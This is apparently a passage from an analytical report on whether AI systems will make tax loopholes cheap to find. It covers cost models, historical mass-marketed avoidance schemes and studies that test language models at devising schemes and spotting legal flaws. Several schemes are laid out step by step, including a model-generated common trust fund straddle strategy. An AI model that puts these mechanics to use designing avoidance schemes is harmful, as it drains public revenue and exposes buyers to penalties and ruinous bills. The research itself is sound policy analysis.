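Some schemes need companies or business partners that a small actor doesn't have, and the partners' tax positions can matter too. American partnerships, which need at least two partners, can divide different types of income flexibly among them, for instance by giving highly taxed income to the partner with the lowest rate. Guyton and colleagues cite an estimate by Love that these allocations save about $20 billion in tax a year, with 66 per cent of the saving going to the top 1 per cent of earners.

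The Chilean consultants' advice to concentrate services in fewer countries is also useful only to a company that already operates in several. In JATA, Mills, Erickson and Maydew found that corporations with foreign operations, and those with more legal entities, spent more on tax planning. This fits the set-up explanation, though such corporations also have more complicated taxes to plan.

The British case of Ramsay shows how elaborate a scheme can be. According to McBarnet, the scheme used three companies on the taxpayer's side, two on the promoter's, two loans and two liquidations to create an artificial loss. The judges observed that it was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Designers of later schemes responded by spreading the steps over a longer period and recording a business purpose in the minutes, which presumably made schemes more expensive to set up.

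Wier and Reynolds's South African data provide a partial test. The smaller firms with a parent in a tax haven showed no significant sign of profit shifting, so having such a parent isn't enough. But the parent is only part of the set-up, since the firm may still need contracts and staff to make its payments look genuine.

If set-up is the main barrier and only search becomes free, the newcomers will mostly be medium-sized multinationals and others that already have suitable affiliates or partners. Purely domestic businesses and households still won't be able to use these schemes, even if they can find them easily, but they might use simpler loopholes instead.

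### Written opinions and penalties

A professional's opinion can protect a taxpayer from penalties even if it turns out to be wrong. When a taxpayer raises this defence, American courts ask whether the adviser was competent and whether the taxpayer supplied accurate information and relied on the advice in good faith (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*). In February 2026, the US Tax Court found that a taxpayer had reasonable cause to rely on a paid adviser's work on research tax credits (Federal Tax Procedure, *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice*, 2026).

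In the threshold model, this protection lowers $k$. Suppose that a taxpayer who loses must repay the tax saved, which is 10 per cent of the amount at stake, plus a penalty of a fifth of that tax, or 12 per cent in total. If the chance of losing is one in six, the expected loss is 2 per cent, as in the original example. Removing the penalty lowers the expected loss to about 1.7 per cent and the threshold only from $5 million to $4.8 million.

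Now suppose the chance of losing is five in six. The expected loss is then 10 per cent, which cancels out the saving, so the scheme never pays. Without the penalty, the expected loss is 8.3 per cent, and the scheme pays for anyone with more than $24 million at stake. So an opinion makes the most difference to schemes that will probably fail, and only actors with a great deal at stake can profit from those. A court might doubt, though, that anyone relied in good faith on advice about such a weak scheme.

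It is unclear how far AI advice would offer the same protection. *Tax Advice and AI*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, contrasts the costly advice of trained professionals with AI guidance available "at little or no cost". A language model isn't a qualified professional, so a taxpayer who relied on one alone would probably struggle to use the defence. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) says a future case may have to settle whether the defence covers even reliance on an accountant who uses AI.

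AI could therefore make the analysis cheap while the signed opinion stays expensive. If $60,000 of the $100,000 verification cost pays for the signature, free search and free analysis together lower the threshold to $2 million instead of $1.25 million. If the opinion explanation is right and only search becomes free, more people will bring schemes they find to professionals for approval. Cheap search might then increase demand for paid advice, as the reporting rules did in Chile. People who can't afford an opinion would have to choose safer loopholes or risk penalties.

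### The capacity to litigate

A wealthy taxpayer can afford to defend a scheme for years, and the authorities know this. Guyton and colleagues report that the IRS seldom challenges complex partnerships, and that disputes over them can last for years and strain its resources. McBarnet found similar caution among British accounting regulators, who feared that losing in court would encourage more avoidance. They had a standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions, but by 2001 they had used it only once, against a small company.

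Ordinary taxpayers usually go to court without this advantage. In Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*, Judge Mark Holmes says that people without a lawyer bring more than three-quarters of the US Tax Court's cases. That share doesn't measure how often they lose, and many of their cases have nothing to do with loopholes.

If poorly defended actors expect to lose 6 per cent of the amount at stake instead of 2 per cent, their net gain falls from 8 cents on the dollar to 4. Free search then lowers their threshold from $10 million only to $5 million, which is the threshold well-defended actors already have when they pay for search.

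Small actors may have one advantage, because the authorities are less likely to notice them. If they expect no challenge, free search lowers their threshold to $2 million, below that of a large firm with excellent lawyers. The litigation explanation therefore predicts that newcomers will prefer schemes that authorities rarely check and will do badly when challenged.

### Influence over the rules

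Large actors can also affect which loopholes exist and how long they last. After the British courts took a tougher approach to tax avoidance in the 1980s, the professional bodies for lawyers and accountants lobbied the Inland Revenue, HMRC's predecessor, and negotiated how it would apply the new approach. McBarnet also reports that the accounting standard on reporting substance took nine years and four drafts. Companies asked for guidance on what it meant, and some then treated the resulting examples as new rules to work around.

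Movement between government and the profession offers another route. An interviewee told Bustos and colleagues that the person who wrote Chile's transfer-pricing regulation later took a very well-paid job at a Big Four accountancy firm. In the career data, most auditors who left the tax authority also went to Big Four firms. These hires probably give the firms valuable inside knowledge, but they don't show that the firms shaped the regulation.

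Free search would do little to reduce this kind of advantage. Smaller actors could find an exemption that a large industry had lobbied for, but often they wouldn't qualify for it. They would also have fewer people to argue for them when the government proposed closing a loophole they used.

### Secrecy

KPMG tried to keep the Isle of Man scheme to its own clients. Under a script in the papers Cornut St-Pierre studied, staff were to begin the first client meeting by explaining that the strategy was proprietary and must not get "on the streets". Clients had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not use the strategy again without KPMG's consent. Anyone else who wanted the scheme had to pay for their own search.

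Free search would have a larger effect under the secrecy explanation than under the other rival explanations. An outsider wouldn't need to see KPMG's papers if an AI system could combine the same Manx and Canadian provisions, but would still lack KPMG's legal opinions and guidelines. Secrecy would therefore protect an idea less well, but the work of verifying it would keep much of its value.

### Attitude to law

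The threshold model predicts that every actor above the threshold will use the scheme. HMRC's risk ratings and the refunds that large American companies left unclaimed suggest that many don't. One explanation is the attitude McBarnet describes, since not every firm wants a way round the rules.

Differences in attitude can explain why two equally rich firms behave differently, but they can explain the concentration among large actors only if large actors are more willing to exploit loopholes. None of the studies above measured willingness across firms of different sizes. Small firms may never have had an affordable scheme to accept or refuse.

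Advisers may also change their clients' attitudes. A consultant in Chile said that before the reform, companies "did little or nothing about transfer pricing", and many started to plan only after repeated sales pitches. If search became free and attitudes stayed the same, the newcomers would be people who already wanted a way round the rule but didn't know how to find one. A language model that only answers questions would help them, but it wouldn't persuade everyone else to look for a way round the rule, as consultants do.

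## What happened when loopholes became cheap to copy, before AI?

When a promoter sells one loophole to many buyers, each pays only a small part of the search cost. If 200 clients shared the $200,000 search in the threshold model, each would pay $1,000. The mass-marketing of tax schemes is therefore the closest historical evidence of what happens when search costs no longer keep buyers out.

The comparison with AI search is loose, because promoters made loopholes cheap to copy but still needed specialists to find new ones. Buyers also shared more than the search. One legal opinion could serve many of them with small changes, and the same companies and friendly bank could carry out the plan for all of them.

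### Rossminster

Rossminster was the most notorious British tax scheme promoter of the 1970s. The accountant Ron Plummer set it up in 1973, and it soon concentrated on schemes devised with Roy Tucker. The barrister Graham Aaronson, writing in Tax Journal (2016), says they turned out schemes "like cars on a production line". The buyers were high earners who paid fees equal to a substantial share of the tax they hoped to save. At the time, the top rate of income tax was 83 per cent on earnings and 98 per cent on investment income, and the courts still read tax statutes literally.

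Aaronson also describes a scheme that advisers built solely for the actress Julie Christie. It involved three trusts, more than 20 documents and more than 40 people and organisations. A ready-made scheme spared the buyer most of this work. In the schemes behind the Ramsay litigation, the client only had to state the size of the gain to be cancelled, and the promoter filled in the other figures. One buyer in 1975 paid £9,615 in fees and interest for a claimed capital loss of £312,470. At the 30 per cent rate of capital gains tax, the loss would have saved about £94,000, so the scheme cost roughly a tenth of the tax it was meant to save.

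An earlier product used a bank in the Slater Walker group, where Plummer and Tucker had worked together. The facts appear in the House of Lords' *Moodie v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1993). Someone who promised to pay an annuity for several years could deduct the payments from taxable income, and a charity that received them paid no tax. In March 1971 a Mr Moodie paid £3,693 for a plan that worked like this:

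1. The bank lent £59,400 to a charity formed for the purpose. The charity paid the money to Moodie, who promised it £12,000 a year for five years.
2. Moodie spent the £59,400 on promissory notes worth £60,000 from another company in the bank's group. The money passed through two more hands and was back at the bank the same day.
3. Each year the company paid Moodie £12,000 on the notes, he paid £12,000 to the charity, and the charity sent it back to the company through an intermediary.

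Apart from the fee, nobody was better or worse off. But the £12,000 counted as the amount left after tax, so Moodie could claim even larger deductions, totalling £99,460.

In 1979 the House of Lords upheld a scheme almost identical to Moodie's. It rejected Moodie's in 1993, after it had decided in Ramsay that it could look at a circle of transactions as a whole. Lord Keith, who had been in the majority in 1979, said he would have decided that case the other way if the Inland Revenue had made the argument that won in Ramsay. So Moodie could not have bought a reliable answer in 1971, at any price, about whether the scheme worked.

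Parliament acted sooner than the courts, but it still took years. According to a written answer in Hansard (1978), it ended tax relief for the annuity scheme from 29 March 1977, six years after Moodie bought his. Another answer in Hansard (1978) gives the same date for the legislation against the kind of scheme that the taxpayer in Ramsay had used in 1973.

By then promoters were selling a scheme based on commodity trading. The buyer took a 90 per cent share in a partnership with a trading company. A bank controlled by the promoters lent most of the money, and the buyer put in only the fee. The partnership placed opposite bets on commodity prices, so a loss on one side came with a gain on the other. It closed the losing side first. The buyer, who had agreed in advance to leave at that point, set the loss against other income.

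Joel Barnett, the Treasury minister responsible, told the Commons that three known schemes had put nearly £200 million of tax at stake in 1976–77 (Hansard, 1978). John Pardoe, a Liberal MP and member of the London Metal Exchange, called the estimate "poppycock" in the same debate. He had searched the City for anyone involved.

Barnett also said that promoters had more schemes ready for when the government stopped this one. The Chancellor had made the same complaint in that April's Budget speech: "when one is detected, the next is immediately sold" (Hansard, 1978). The government therefore backdated the patch to April 1976, more than 18 months before its first public warning. It is unclear how much this recovered, and a minister said that no figures were available (Hansard, 1984).

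Some MPs wanted traders to be able to ask the Revenue in advance whether the new law would apply to them. Barnett objected that promoters would submit one scheme after another until "eventually they got one that was right". Promoters could then have used the Revenue to check their schemes for them.

*The Rossminster Affair*, a history by the fan site LedZepNews that draws on two books about the firm Rossminster, describes a tax scheme that Led Zeppelin bought from the firm. In 1978 the band's members and their manager sold the companies that received their royalties to a charity that ran a Shakespearean theatre. A company owned by a charity could donate its profits to the charity and pay no corporation tax on them. Offshore companies then exchanged promissory notes in a sequence meant to leave the musicians with their money untaxed. Rossminster put £91 million of profits through the charity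 within four years. The band settled for about £2.4 million in 1984, and one of the books concludes that the scheme had gained them only a six-year delay.

Tax officials and police raided Rossminster in July 1979. Four years later, according to Hansard, the Attorney-General told Parliament that nobody would face criminal proceedings, although the Revenue would pursue tax, interest and penalties.

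Rossminster's mass-produced avoidance schemes did not reach people of modest means. Its known clients were businesses, entertainers and other high earners. Very high tax rates explain some of the demand, but Barnett said most of the schemes targeted company and capital gains taxes, which were charged at 30 to 52 per cent.

### American shelters

The American tax shelter market of the 1990s had equally rich buyers and more respectable sellers. In *The New Market in Corporate Tax Shelters* (1999), the Stanford law professor Joseph Bankman described how advisers had moved from designing shelters for one company to selling the same shelter to many. He estimated that the shelters cost the government about $10 billion a year, though the sellers' secrecy made any estimate uncertain.

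KPMG sold shelters to wealthy individuals too. The Senate investigators found that between 1997 and 2001 it sold the four schemes they examined to more than 350 people, for at least $124 million in fees. It used a telemarketing centre to find buyers. KPMG did not register one of the schemes with the tax authority, after comparing in an internal memo the average fee of $360,000 with the largest penalty it expected for not registering, which was $31,000 per sale.

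Ernst & Young also sold tax avoidance schemes, which helped roughly 200 clients avoid about $2 billion in tax and earned the firm about $123 million, according to *Tax Avoidance Schemes*, an article by the training company accountingcpd. On average, each client avoided $10 million in tax and paid $615,000 in fees, or about 6 cents per dollar of tax avoided. Copying had made the schemes cheap relative to the tax they saved, but only people with very large tax bills could use them.

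The American sellers bore more of the loss than Rossminster's clients might have expected Rossminster to bear. Ernst & Young paid $123 million, equal to its fees, to avoid prosecution. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million, several times what it had earned from the four schemes. The sellers' clients still owed back taxes, and many sued.

The KPMG case is also the clearest example of falling legal quality. The firm's reputation and formal opinions made the schemes look carefully checked, but some of its own staff had doubted them from the start. Buyers who relied on the brand instead of paying for an independent opinion saved money, but their schemes were checked less thoroughly.

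### Australian investment schemes

In Australia, mass-marketed tax schemes reached people on ordinary wages. Earlier, in the "bottom of the harbour" schemes of the 1970s, promoters stripped companies of their assets before their tax fell due, then transferred the shells to people with little money and no interest in the companies' past. The Australian Taxation Office later counted 6,688 companies and put the revenue involved at between A$500 million and A$1 billion. Parliament made the practice a crime in 1980.

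The schemes of the 1990s were aimed at individuals. A promoter sold stakes in a project such as a plantation or a film and arranged a loan for most of the price, which the investor often had to repay only out of the project's income. For example, an investor might pay A$10,000 in cash, borrow A$30,000 from a lender connected to the promoter, and deduct the full A$40,000. At a tax rate of 47 per cent, this saved A$18,800, so the investor was A$8,800 ahead even if the project never earned anything. McBarnet compares these schemes to Ramsay, a more complex version of the same kind of circular arrangement.

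About 42,000 people took part, including many miners in Kalgoorlie, Western Australia. Such a scheme was easy to join because the buyer needed only a taxable wage and some cash, and the promoter supplied the rest. Many investors believed they were making a real investment with a tax benefit attached. They had not gone looking for a loophole and often didn't know they were using one.

The tax office had accepted many of the deductions when investors first claimed them. In 1998 it began to disallow them in large numbers, going back several years and adding interest and penalties. McBarnet reports that its staff faced complaints that this was retrospective. The complaint in Britain in 1978 was about Parliament changing the law for past years. The Australian office said it was applying existing law, but investors who had received refunds years earlier saw little difference. In 2002 the office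 offered most investors a settlement without interest or penalties, though they still had to repay much of the tax.

### British loan schemes

British loan schemes were first sold to wealthier buyers and later to less wealthy ones. The employer paid money into a trust, which lent it to the employee. A loan isn't income, so supposedly no income tax was due. Employees often understood that they would never have to repay the loan. Tax Policy Associates (2024), a research organisation that investigates tax avoidance, identifies Paul Baxendale-Walker as an originator of this structure. He sold variants to many clients, and in one case he charged £612,000, 10 per cent of the trust's value. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that money paid into such a trust for an employee's work was taxable earnings.

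High earners bought later versions too. According to the Bailiwick Express, a Channel Islands news site, clients of a scheme called Hyrax left their jobs and were "rehired" by a UK trust. The trust paid them the minimum wage and supplied the rest of their income as loans through Jersey. Hyrax succeeded K2, which became notorious in 2012 when newspapers reported that the comedian Jimmy Carr used it.

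Other promoters sold schemes to bankers through spam and cold calls. The Independent's *Welbeck Solutions 'tax avoidance factory' snared City bankers* describes one firm that sold investment partnerships and other schemes. A client could shelter £200,000 by putting in as little as £40,000, and Welbeck took a fee of up to £3,000. Hundreds of senior bankers signed up. The fee was a small part of the client's cost, and selling to one more client cost the firm little more than a telephone call.

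The loan schemes reached a much poorer market when promoters sold them to contractors, who work for a series of clients and are often paid through an intermediary company. Tax Policy Associates (2024) reports that Douglas Barrowman made more than £100 million from schemes that his businesses sold to people on modest incomes. Suppose a contractor earns £60,000. The promoter's company might keep £9,000, pay a wage of £10,000 and lend the contractor the other £41,000. The contractor takes home £51,000 and needs no trust, foreign company or lawyer of their own. If the scheme fails, the contractor owes tax on the £41,000, while the promoter still has the £9,000.

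All of those schemes failed, according to Tax Policy Associates. Many clients went bankrupt and at least two killed themselves. After the schemes failed, clients were directed to another company, which sold them a second scheme that was supposed to eliminate their tax bills. Tax Policy Associates calls this scheme legally hopeless and alleges that it relied on false documents. By this stage, sellers didn't need to find a gap in a rule as long as buyers couldn't tell whether there was one.

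The National Audit Office reported in November 2012 that promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes to HMRC in eight years. HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, with an estimated £10.2 billion of tax at risk, or about £250,000 a case. So although some schemes reached people on modest incomes, people and companies with much larger tax bills probably still accounted for most of the tax at risk.

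HMRC won 86 per cent of its avoidance cases in court in 2011–12. Aaronson counted 38 later cases in the higher courts, of which taxpayers won only seven. These results are limited evidence that mass-market schemes were legally weak, because HMRC had some choice over which cases to fight. Aaronson also thinks that public anger about avoidance influenced the judges. If so, the same scheme might have won in 1975 and lost in 2014.

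HMRC knew about loan schemes for years before it stopped them. The government announced broad legislation against them in December 2010, but promoters adapted. The government then created the loan charge, which took effect in April 2019 and treated all of a person's outstanding loans as income in a single tax year. The charge originally covered loans made as far back as 1999. HMRC estimated that it would affect up to 50,000 people, some of whom faced many years' tax in one bill.

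A 2019 review led the government to exempt loans made before December 2010 and let people spread the income over three years. In a second review, the tax adviser Ray McCann reported in November 2025 that many people still could not pay. The government accepted most of his recommendations and promised lower bills to those who had not yet settled. At the start of 2026, it was still working out how to collect tax on schemes that some contractors had joined more than a decade earlier.

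The promoters faced less risk. TaxWatch (2022), a research group, says Britain has long preferred to recover money through civil procedures rather than prosecute people. It argues that the conduct of those involved in several avoidance schemes "could appear dishonest", though only a jury could decide whether it was.

### Why some schemes spread further than others

In all of these cases the buyer paid only a fraction of the search cost, so search costs can't explain why Rossminster and the American firms sold to the rich while the Australian schemes and the later loan schemes reached people on ordinary wages. Set-up costs are a better explanation. An investor in a plantation or a contractor with a loan only had to sign the papers, while the American schemes needed large bank loans and a tax bill big enough to justify them.

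Profit also influenced which clients promoters sought. A firm that can charge one client $615,000 has little reason to pursue people who can pay only a few thousand. Contractors became attractive clients because a promoter could take a share of every payslip and process thousands of them in the same way.

It is harder to show that the schemes became legally weaker. The annuity scheme won in the country's highest court and most of the later loan schemes had no such success, but judges had become much less tolerant in between. The incentive to sell weak schemes is clearer. Promoters usually collected their fees long before anyone tested a scheme, and buyers could not easily judge its quality. Poorer buyers could spend less on a second opinion, so they probably bought the worst schemes.

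Authorities often noticed a scheme well before they could stop it. Mass-marketing helped them, since thousands of tax returns with the same odd deduction are easier to spot than one, and a single test case can settle many claims. But by the time the case was over, thousands of people owed money that they had already spent. It is harder for a government to pursue 40,000 voters to the end than one rich client, and the British and Australian governments both ended up reducing the bills.

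Promoters sold thousands of copies of a few designs and often replaced them with close variants, such as the annuity plan's "mark II" and K2's successor, Hyrax. If AI makes loopholes cheap to find, people searching separately might instead find different loopholes, or different forms of the same one. These would be harder to detect from tax returns and harder to settle with one test case.

Promoters cold-called people and persuaded many who would never have looked for a scheme themselves. They supplied the companies and loans as well as the idea. The spread of the Australian and British schemes therefore probably overstates how many people would use loopholes if only the search became free.

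## How well do AI systems find gaps in rules when asked?

Promoters could sell a scheme thousands of times, but they still needed a specialist to design it. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether language models can do the specialist's job. They collected 36 American tax schemes, 29 of them from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of schemes it considers abusive. The other seven came from court cases, an IRS news release and two well-known drafting flaws in the 2017 tax act.

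The IRS describes such schemes only in outline, to avoid giving taxpayers instructions. A tax lawyer had to work out the steps, which took at least nine hours per scheme. Many of these lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, reconstructing and checking each scheme would cost at least $9,000, not counting the work of devising it in the first place.

In one of the schemes, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The aim is for an American taxpayer to claim the $80 loss while the foreigner keeps property rights worth as much as the asset. The solution takes five steps and uses a trust and a sub-trust.

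In the hardest task, a model received the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and had to devise a complete scheme. A tax lawyer graded each plan from 0 to 3, giving a 3 if it worked under the law supplied, met the goal and made basic commercial sense, even if it looked nothing like the known scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview got a 3 in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of o1-preview's other plans got a 0.

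Blair-Stanek and colleagues also gave newer models the easier task of filling in one missing step of a known scheme. They tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The best result was a full match on only slightly more than half of the 144 blanks. The models' training data almost certainly included public descriptions of these schemes, so the low scores suggest that the models hadn't memorised much.

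Producing eleven working schemes is impressive, but the lawyer had already done much of the searching in preparing the prompts, picking out the few provisions that mattered and cutting documents of up to hundreds of pages down to the relevant passages. KPMG's staff had no such help when they noticed that an obscure type of Manx company might be useful under Canadian tax law. The test measures how well a model combines provisions that someone has already chosen, and a person without a tax lawyer wouldn't know which ones to choose.

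### The common trust fund strategy

One of o1-preview's eleven successes appears to be new. Its prompt included the law on common trust funds, in which a bank pools and invests the money of several trusts. It also covered straddles, which are pairs of opposite financial bets, or "legs", where one leg gains whatever the other loses. With invented figures, the plan works like this:

1. The taxpayer holds 90 per cent of a common trust fund and other participants hold 10 per cent. The fund enters a straddle. One leg loses $1 million and the other gains $1 million, so overall the fund has neither made nor lost money.
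2. The fund closes the losing leg. The loss passes to the participants in proportion to their shares, so the taxpayer can claim $900,000 of it.
3. The other participants put new money into the fund, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 30 per cent.
4. In a later accounting period, but in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning leg. The taxpayer reports only $300,000 of the gain and the others report $700,000.

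The taxpayer now has a net loss of $600,000 to set against other income, although the straddle as a whole lost nothing. The other participants have a taxable gain, so presumably the plan works only if they pay little tax or have losses of their own. Congress had restricted using straddles to create tax losses, but the plan avoids the restriction by closing both legs in the same tax year.

British promoters used the same underlying idea in commodity-trading partnerships in the 1970s. The novelty is in the American legal parts that o1-preview used to get a similar result. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier example. They can't rule out that a private planning document was in the training data, but they think this unlikely because advisers guard such documents closely.

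*ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), an article for tax professionals by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, calls the strategy "probably a loser in court" and says that a taxpayer would probably have to report it to the IRS. The strategy could still get the top grade, which meant only that it worked under the provisions in the prompt. A judge can apply the rest of tax law, and American courts, like the British judges in Ramsay, sometimes disregard a transaction that has no purpose apart from saving tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues still thought the strategy should be a "wake-up call" about the risk AI poses to tax revenue.

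### Telling good plans from bad ones

A success rate of 11 in 36 would hardly matter if a model could reliably reject its own bad plans. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether models can tell good plans from bad by asking them about the 36 known schemes and a broken version of each, in which the lawyer had changed one step so that the plan clearly failed. In the scheme with the $80 loss, for example, the lawyer gave control of the sub-trust to the foreigner instead of the American taxpayer.

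For each question, the researchers asked both whether the plan was *viable*, meaning it had a reasonable basis in law, and whether it was *correct*, meaning it would stand up in court. A taxpayer who discloses a viable plan may avoid penalties even if it fails. For comparison, the researchers included Llama 3.3, a Meta model without the reasoning training.

| Model | Known schemes called viable (of 36) | Broken plans called viable (of 36) |
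|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, no expert would have called any of the broken plans viable. The three reasoning models never called a broken plan correct, but this result was built into the test. At first, the models kept making unwarranted assumptions that let the broken plans succeed, so the researchers rewrote the plans to exclude those assumptions until all three models rejected every one as incorrect. The rewriting probably also made the plans easier to reject as unviable, so the figures in the table may overstate the models' ability.

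The models also graded some of the plans that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 had devised. The researchers compared these grades with the lawyer's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two graders rank the plans in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a grade of 0, and it graded half the plans higher than the lawyer did.

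By a rough calculation, such a filter would help only a little. Suppose a model devises 36 plans, of which 11 work, and o3 screens them with the error rates in the table. It would approve about 11 working plans and 8 that fail, so 56 per cent of the approved plans would work, up from 31 per cent before screening. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the filter, about 44 per cent would work. Real failures may be easier or harder to spot than the lawyer's broken plans, but on these numbers the user would still need a lawyer.

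Models check work much better when they have an answer to compare it with, which someone looking for a new loophole does not have. When a model graded attempts to fill in a single missing step and could see the real step, its grades correlated at 0.89 with a human expert's.

They can also do well on narrow checks. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six newer models simple American tax calculations and added a contradictory fact to some of them. One case stated that Alice and Bob filed jointly and also that they filed separately. The four models that were best at ordinary cases usually calculated the tax anyway, declining to answer at most 15 per cent of the contradictory cases. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged between 75 and 83 per cent of the contradictions.

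Asking the model a second, separate question can catch many errors. Contradictions are easier to catch because both halves are in the text. A tax scheme can also fail because of a court decision that nobody thought to include, and that kind of error is harder to catch.

### Legal zero-days

In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer doesn't yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) applies the term to law. A legal zero-day is a newly discovered flaw in how a law works or how several laws interact. It must take effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official decision, and come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't qualify. It must also seriously disrupt government or society and take weeks or months to fix.

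Their main example comes from Australia. Since 1901, section 44(i) of the constitution has barred dual citizens from sitting in Parliament. Other countries' laws can make someone a citizen by descent without their knowledge, and in 2017 people discovered, without using AI, that several members of Parliament were dual citizens. The Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The case fits the definition imperfectly because the High Court had to rule on the Deputy Prime Minister and others, although two senators had resigned before any ruling.

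Finding a legal zero-day takes a similar skill to finding a loophole, although a zero-day need not be a way round a rule. Both require tracing how the words of one provision change the effect of another. Sadler and Sherburn tested this skill with puzzles, for which a lawyer made a small, plausible change that broke something important in a real statute. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions meant that the statute no longer covered conduct it was supposed to prohibit. Each puzzle took the lawyer three to ten hours to write.

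The models received the original law and the altered version, and were told to look for serious flaws as if reviewing the text for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the planted flaw most often, in 10 per cent of its attempts. o3 found it in 6.7 per cent, and the other four models found it in 1.9 to 5.2 per cent. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking is not very reliable.

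The puzzles were easier than real searches in some ways, because lawyers had shortened the statutes and the models could compare the two versions. But the scoring was stricter, because each puzzle accepted only one answer and a model that found a different, genuine flaw got no credit. Sadler and Sherburn say that human experts would do much better, but they don't give a human score.

*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes the 2026 journal version of a study that tested AI models on nine puzzles based on law from Australia, the UK, India and Brazil. Four puzzles went unsolved, and success rates on the other five ranged from 3 to 30 per cent. The models had no tools or internet access, and Diakopoulos expects they would have done much better with them.

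### The price of an attempt

The 2025 version also lists what the tests cost. If it used the same nine puzzles, which fits the reported percentages, the cost of each attempt can be calculated from the number of times each model tried the set.

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 5 of 270 | $0.07 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 of 270 | $0.21 | $6 |
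| o3 | 6 of 90 | $0.27 | $4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 90 | $1.03 | $47 |

At these prices, repeated attempts can largely make up for a low success rate. If a model solves a puzzle 3 per cent of the time, a hundred attempts at o3's price cost $27, and if the attempts are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is right. But about 97 of the answers will be wrong, and someone has to find a right one.

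If $g$ is the cost of generating a candidate, $v$ the average cost of checking one and $p$ the share of candidates that work, then

$$\text{cost per working loophole} = \frac{g + v}{p}$$

On the puzzles, each o3 candidate cost $0.27 in computing ($g$), and 1 in 15 worked ($p$). If a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour needs an hour to check each candidate, one working loophole costs about $15,000, of which computing accounts for $4. Even if the lawyer could dismiss most candidates quickly and averaged six minutes on each, the total would be about $1,500.

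AI therefore makes it nearly free to generate candidate loopholes, but not to find ones that work. In the threshold model, $F$ falls almost to zero, but $V$ may rise because the user also has to pay for checking the failures. A human specialist discards most bad ideas before writing anything down, and the search fee covers that work. An AI model includes bad ideas in its output, and they look much like the good ones.

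The formula also shows why better models matter more than cheaper ones. Free computing would cut the $15,000 cost by $4. If half the candidates worked, the cost would fall to about $2,000. A model that could check candidates as reliably as the lawyer would cut it to a few dollars.

Some users will also accept less checking. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that many schemes are viable without being correct, and that taxpayers who use them hope nobody audits them. These taxpayers need a plausible argument, which language models already produce cheaply.

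### Evidence from 2026

The scores above come from models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The versions of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 that devised the tax schemes date from 2024, and the models that attempted the legal puzzles date from the first half of 2025.

*EADC* (2026) tested 24 models on a related task, detecting hidden compliance risks. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher overall than the human baseline, while no open-source model outperformed the human legal experts. Anyone checking a candidate loophole needs to notice when a course of action might break a rule, although finding a way round the rule is a different task.

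A German project came closer to a real search. In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to look for flaws in existing German law, where no lawyer had planted any. They report finding a substantial number that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. They published only examples they thought would cause no serious harm if exploited.

Their examples concern regulations, which are rules the German government makes under powers granted by statute. The constitution requires every regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it, and any part that the cited provision doesn't cover is void. In July 2026 the government amended its regulation on occupational diseases to make the working papers of an expert council confidential. According to Ringe and Folkerts, subsection 1a of the relevant section of the social code gives the government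 the power to do this, but the amendment cited only subsection 1. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, which could help someone who wants to see the papers.

Ringe and Folkerts published this flaw less than three months after it took effect. It is much easier to check than a tax scheme, because a reader can put the regulation, the amendment and the statute side by side and see which subsection is missing. A court would still have to decide whether the rule is void. The government might argue that citing subsection 1 was enough, because subsection 1a refers to "the regulation under subsection 1".

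The published cases establish that language models can find unknown flaws in real legislation, which the earlier puzzles could not do. But these cases are successes, so on their own they can't show how many false leads the models produced. Schneier (2026) judged in *AIs Hacking the Law* that the work was at an early stage but "definitely something that's coming".

### Checking law like software

Software engineers have long had tools that search for flaws and verify them at the same time. Scott Shapiro, a law professor at Yale, used them as the starting point for a November 2026 essay on loopholes. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) recalls a class he taught with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac, in which she explained theorem provers and model checkers. A theorem prover can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the one before. A model checker explores the states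 a program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement.

Microsoft used a model checker to catch errors in device drivers, the software that connects Windows to hardware such as printers, before the drivers reached customers. Faulty drivers were one cause of the "blue screen of death". The essay extends the idea to law, suggesting that machines could find loopholes before lawyers do by applying rules more strictly than the people who wrote them.

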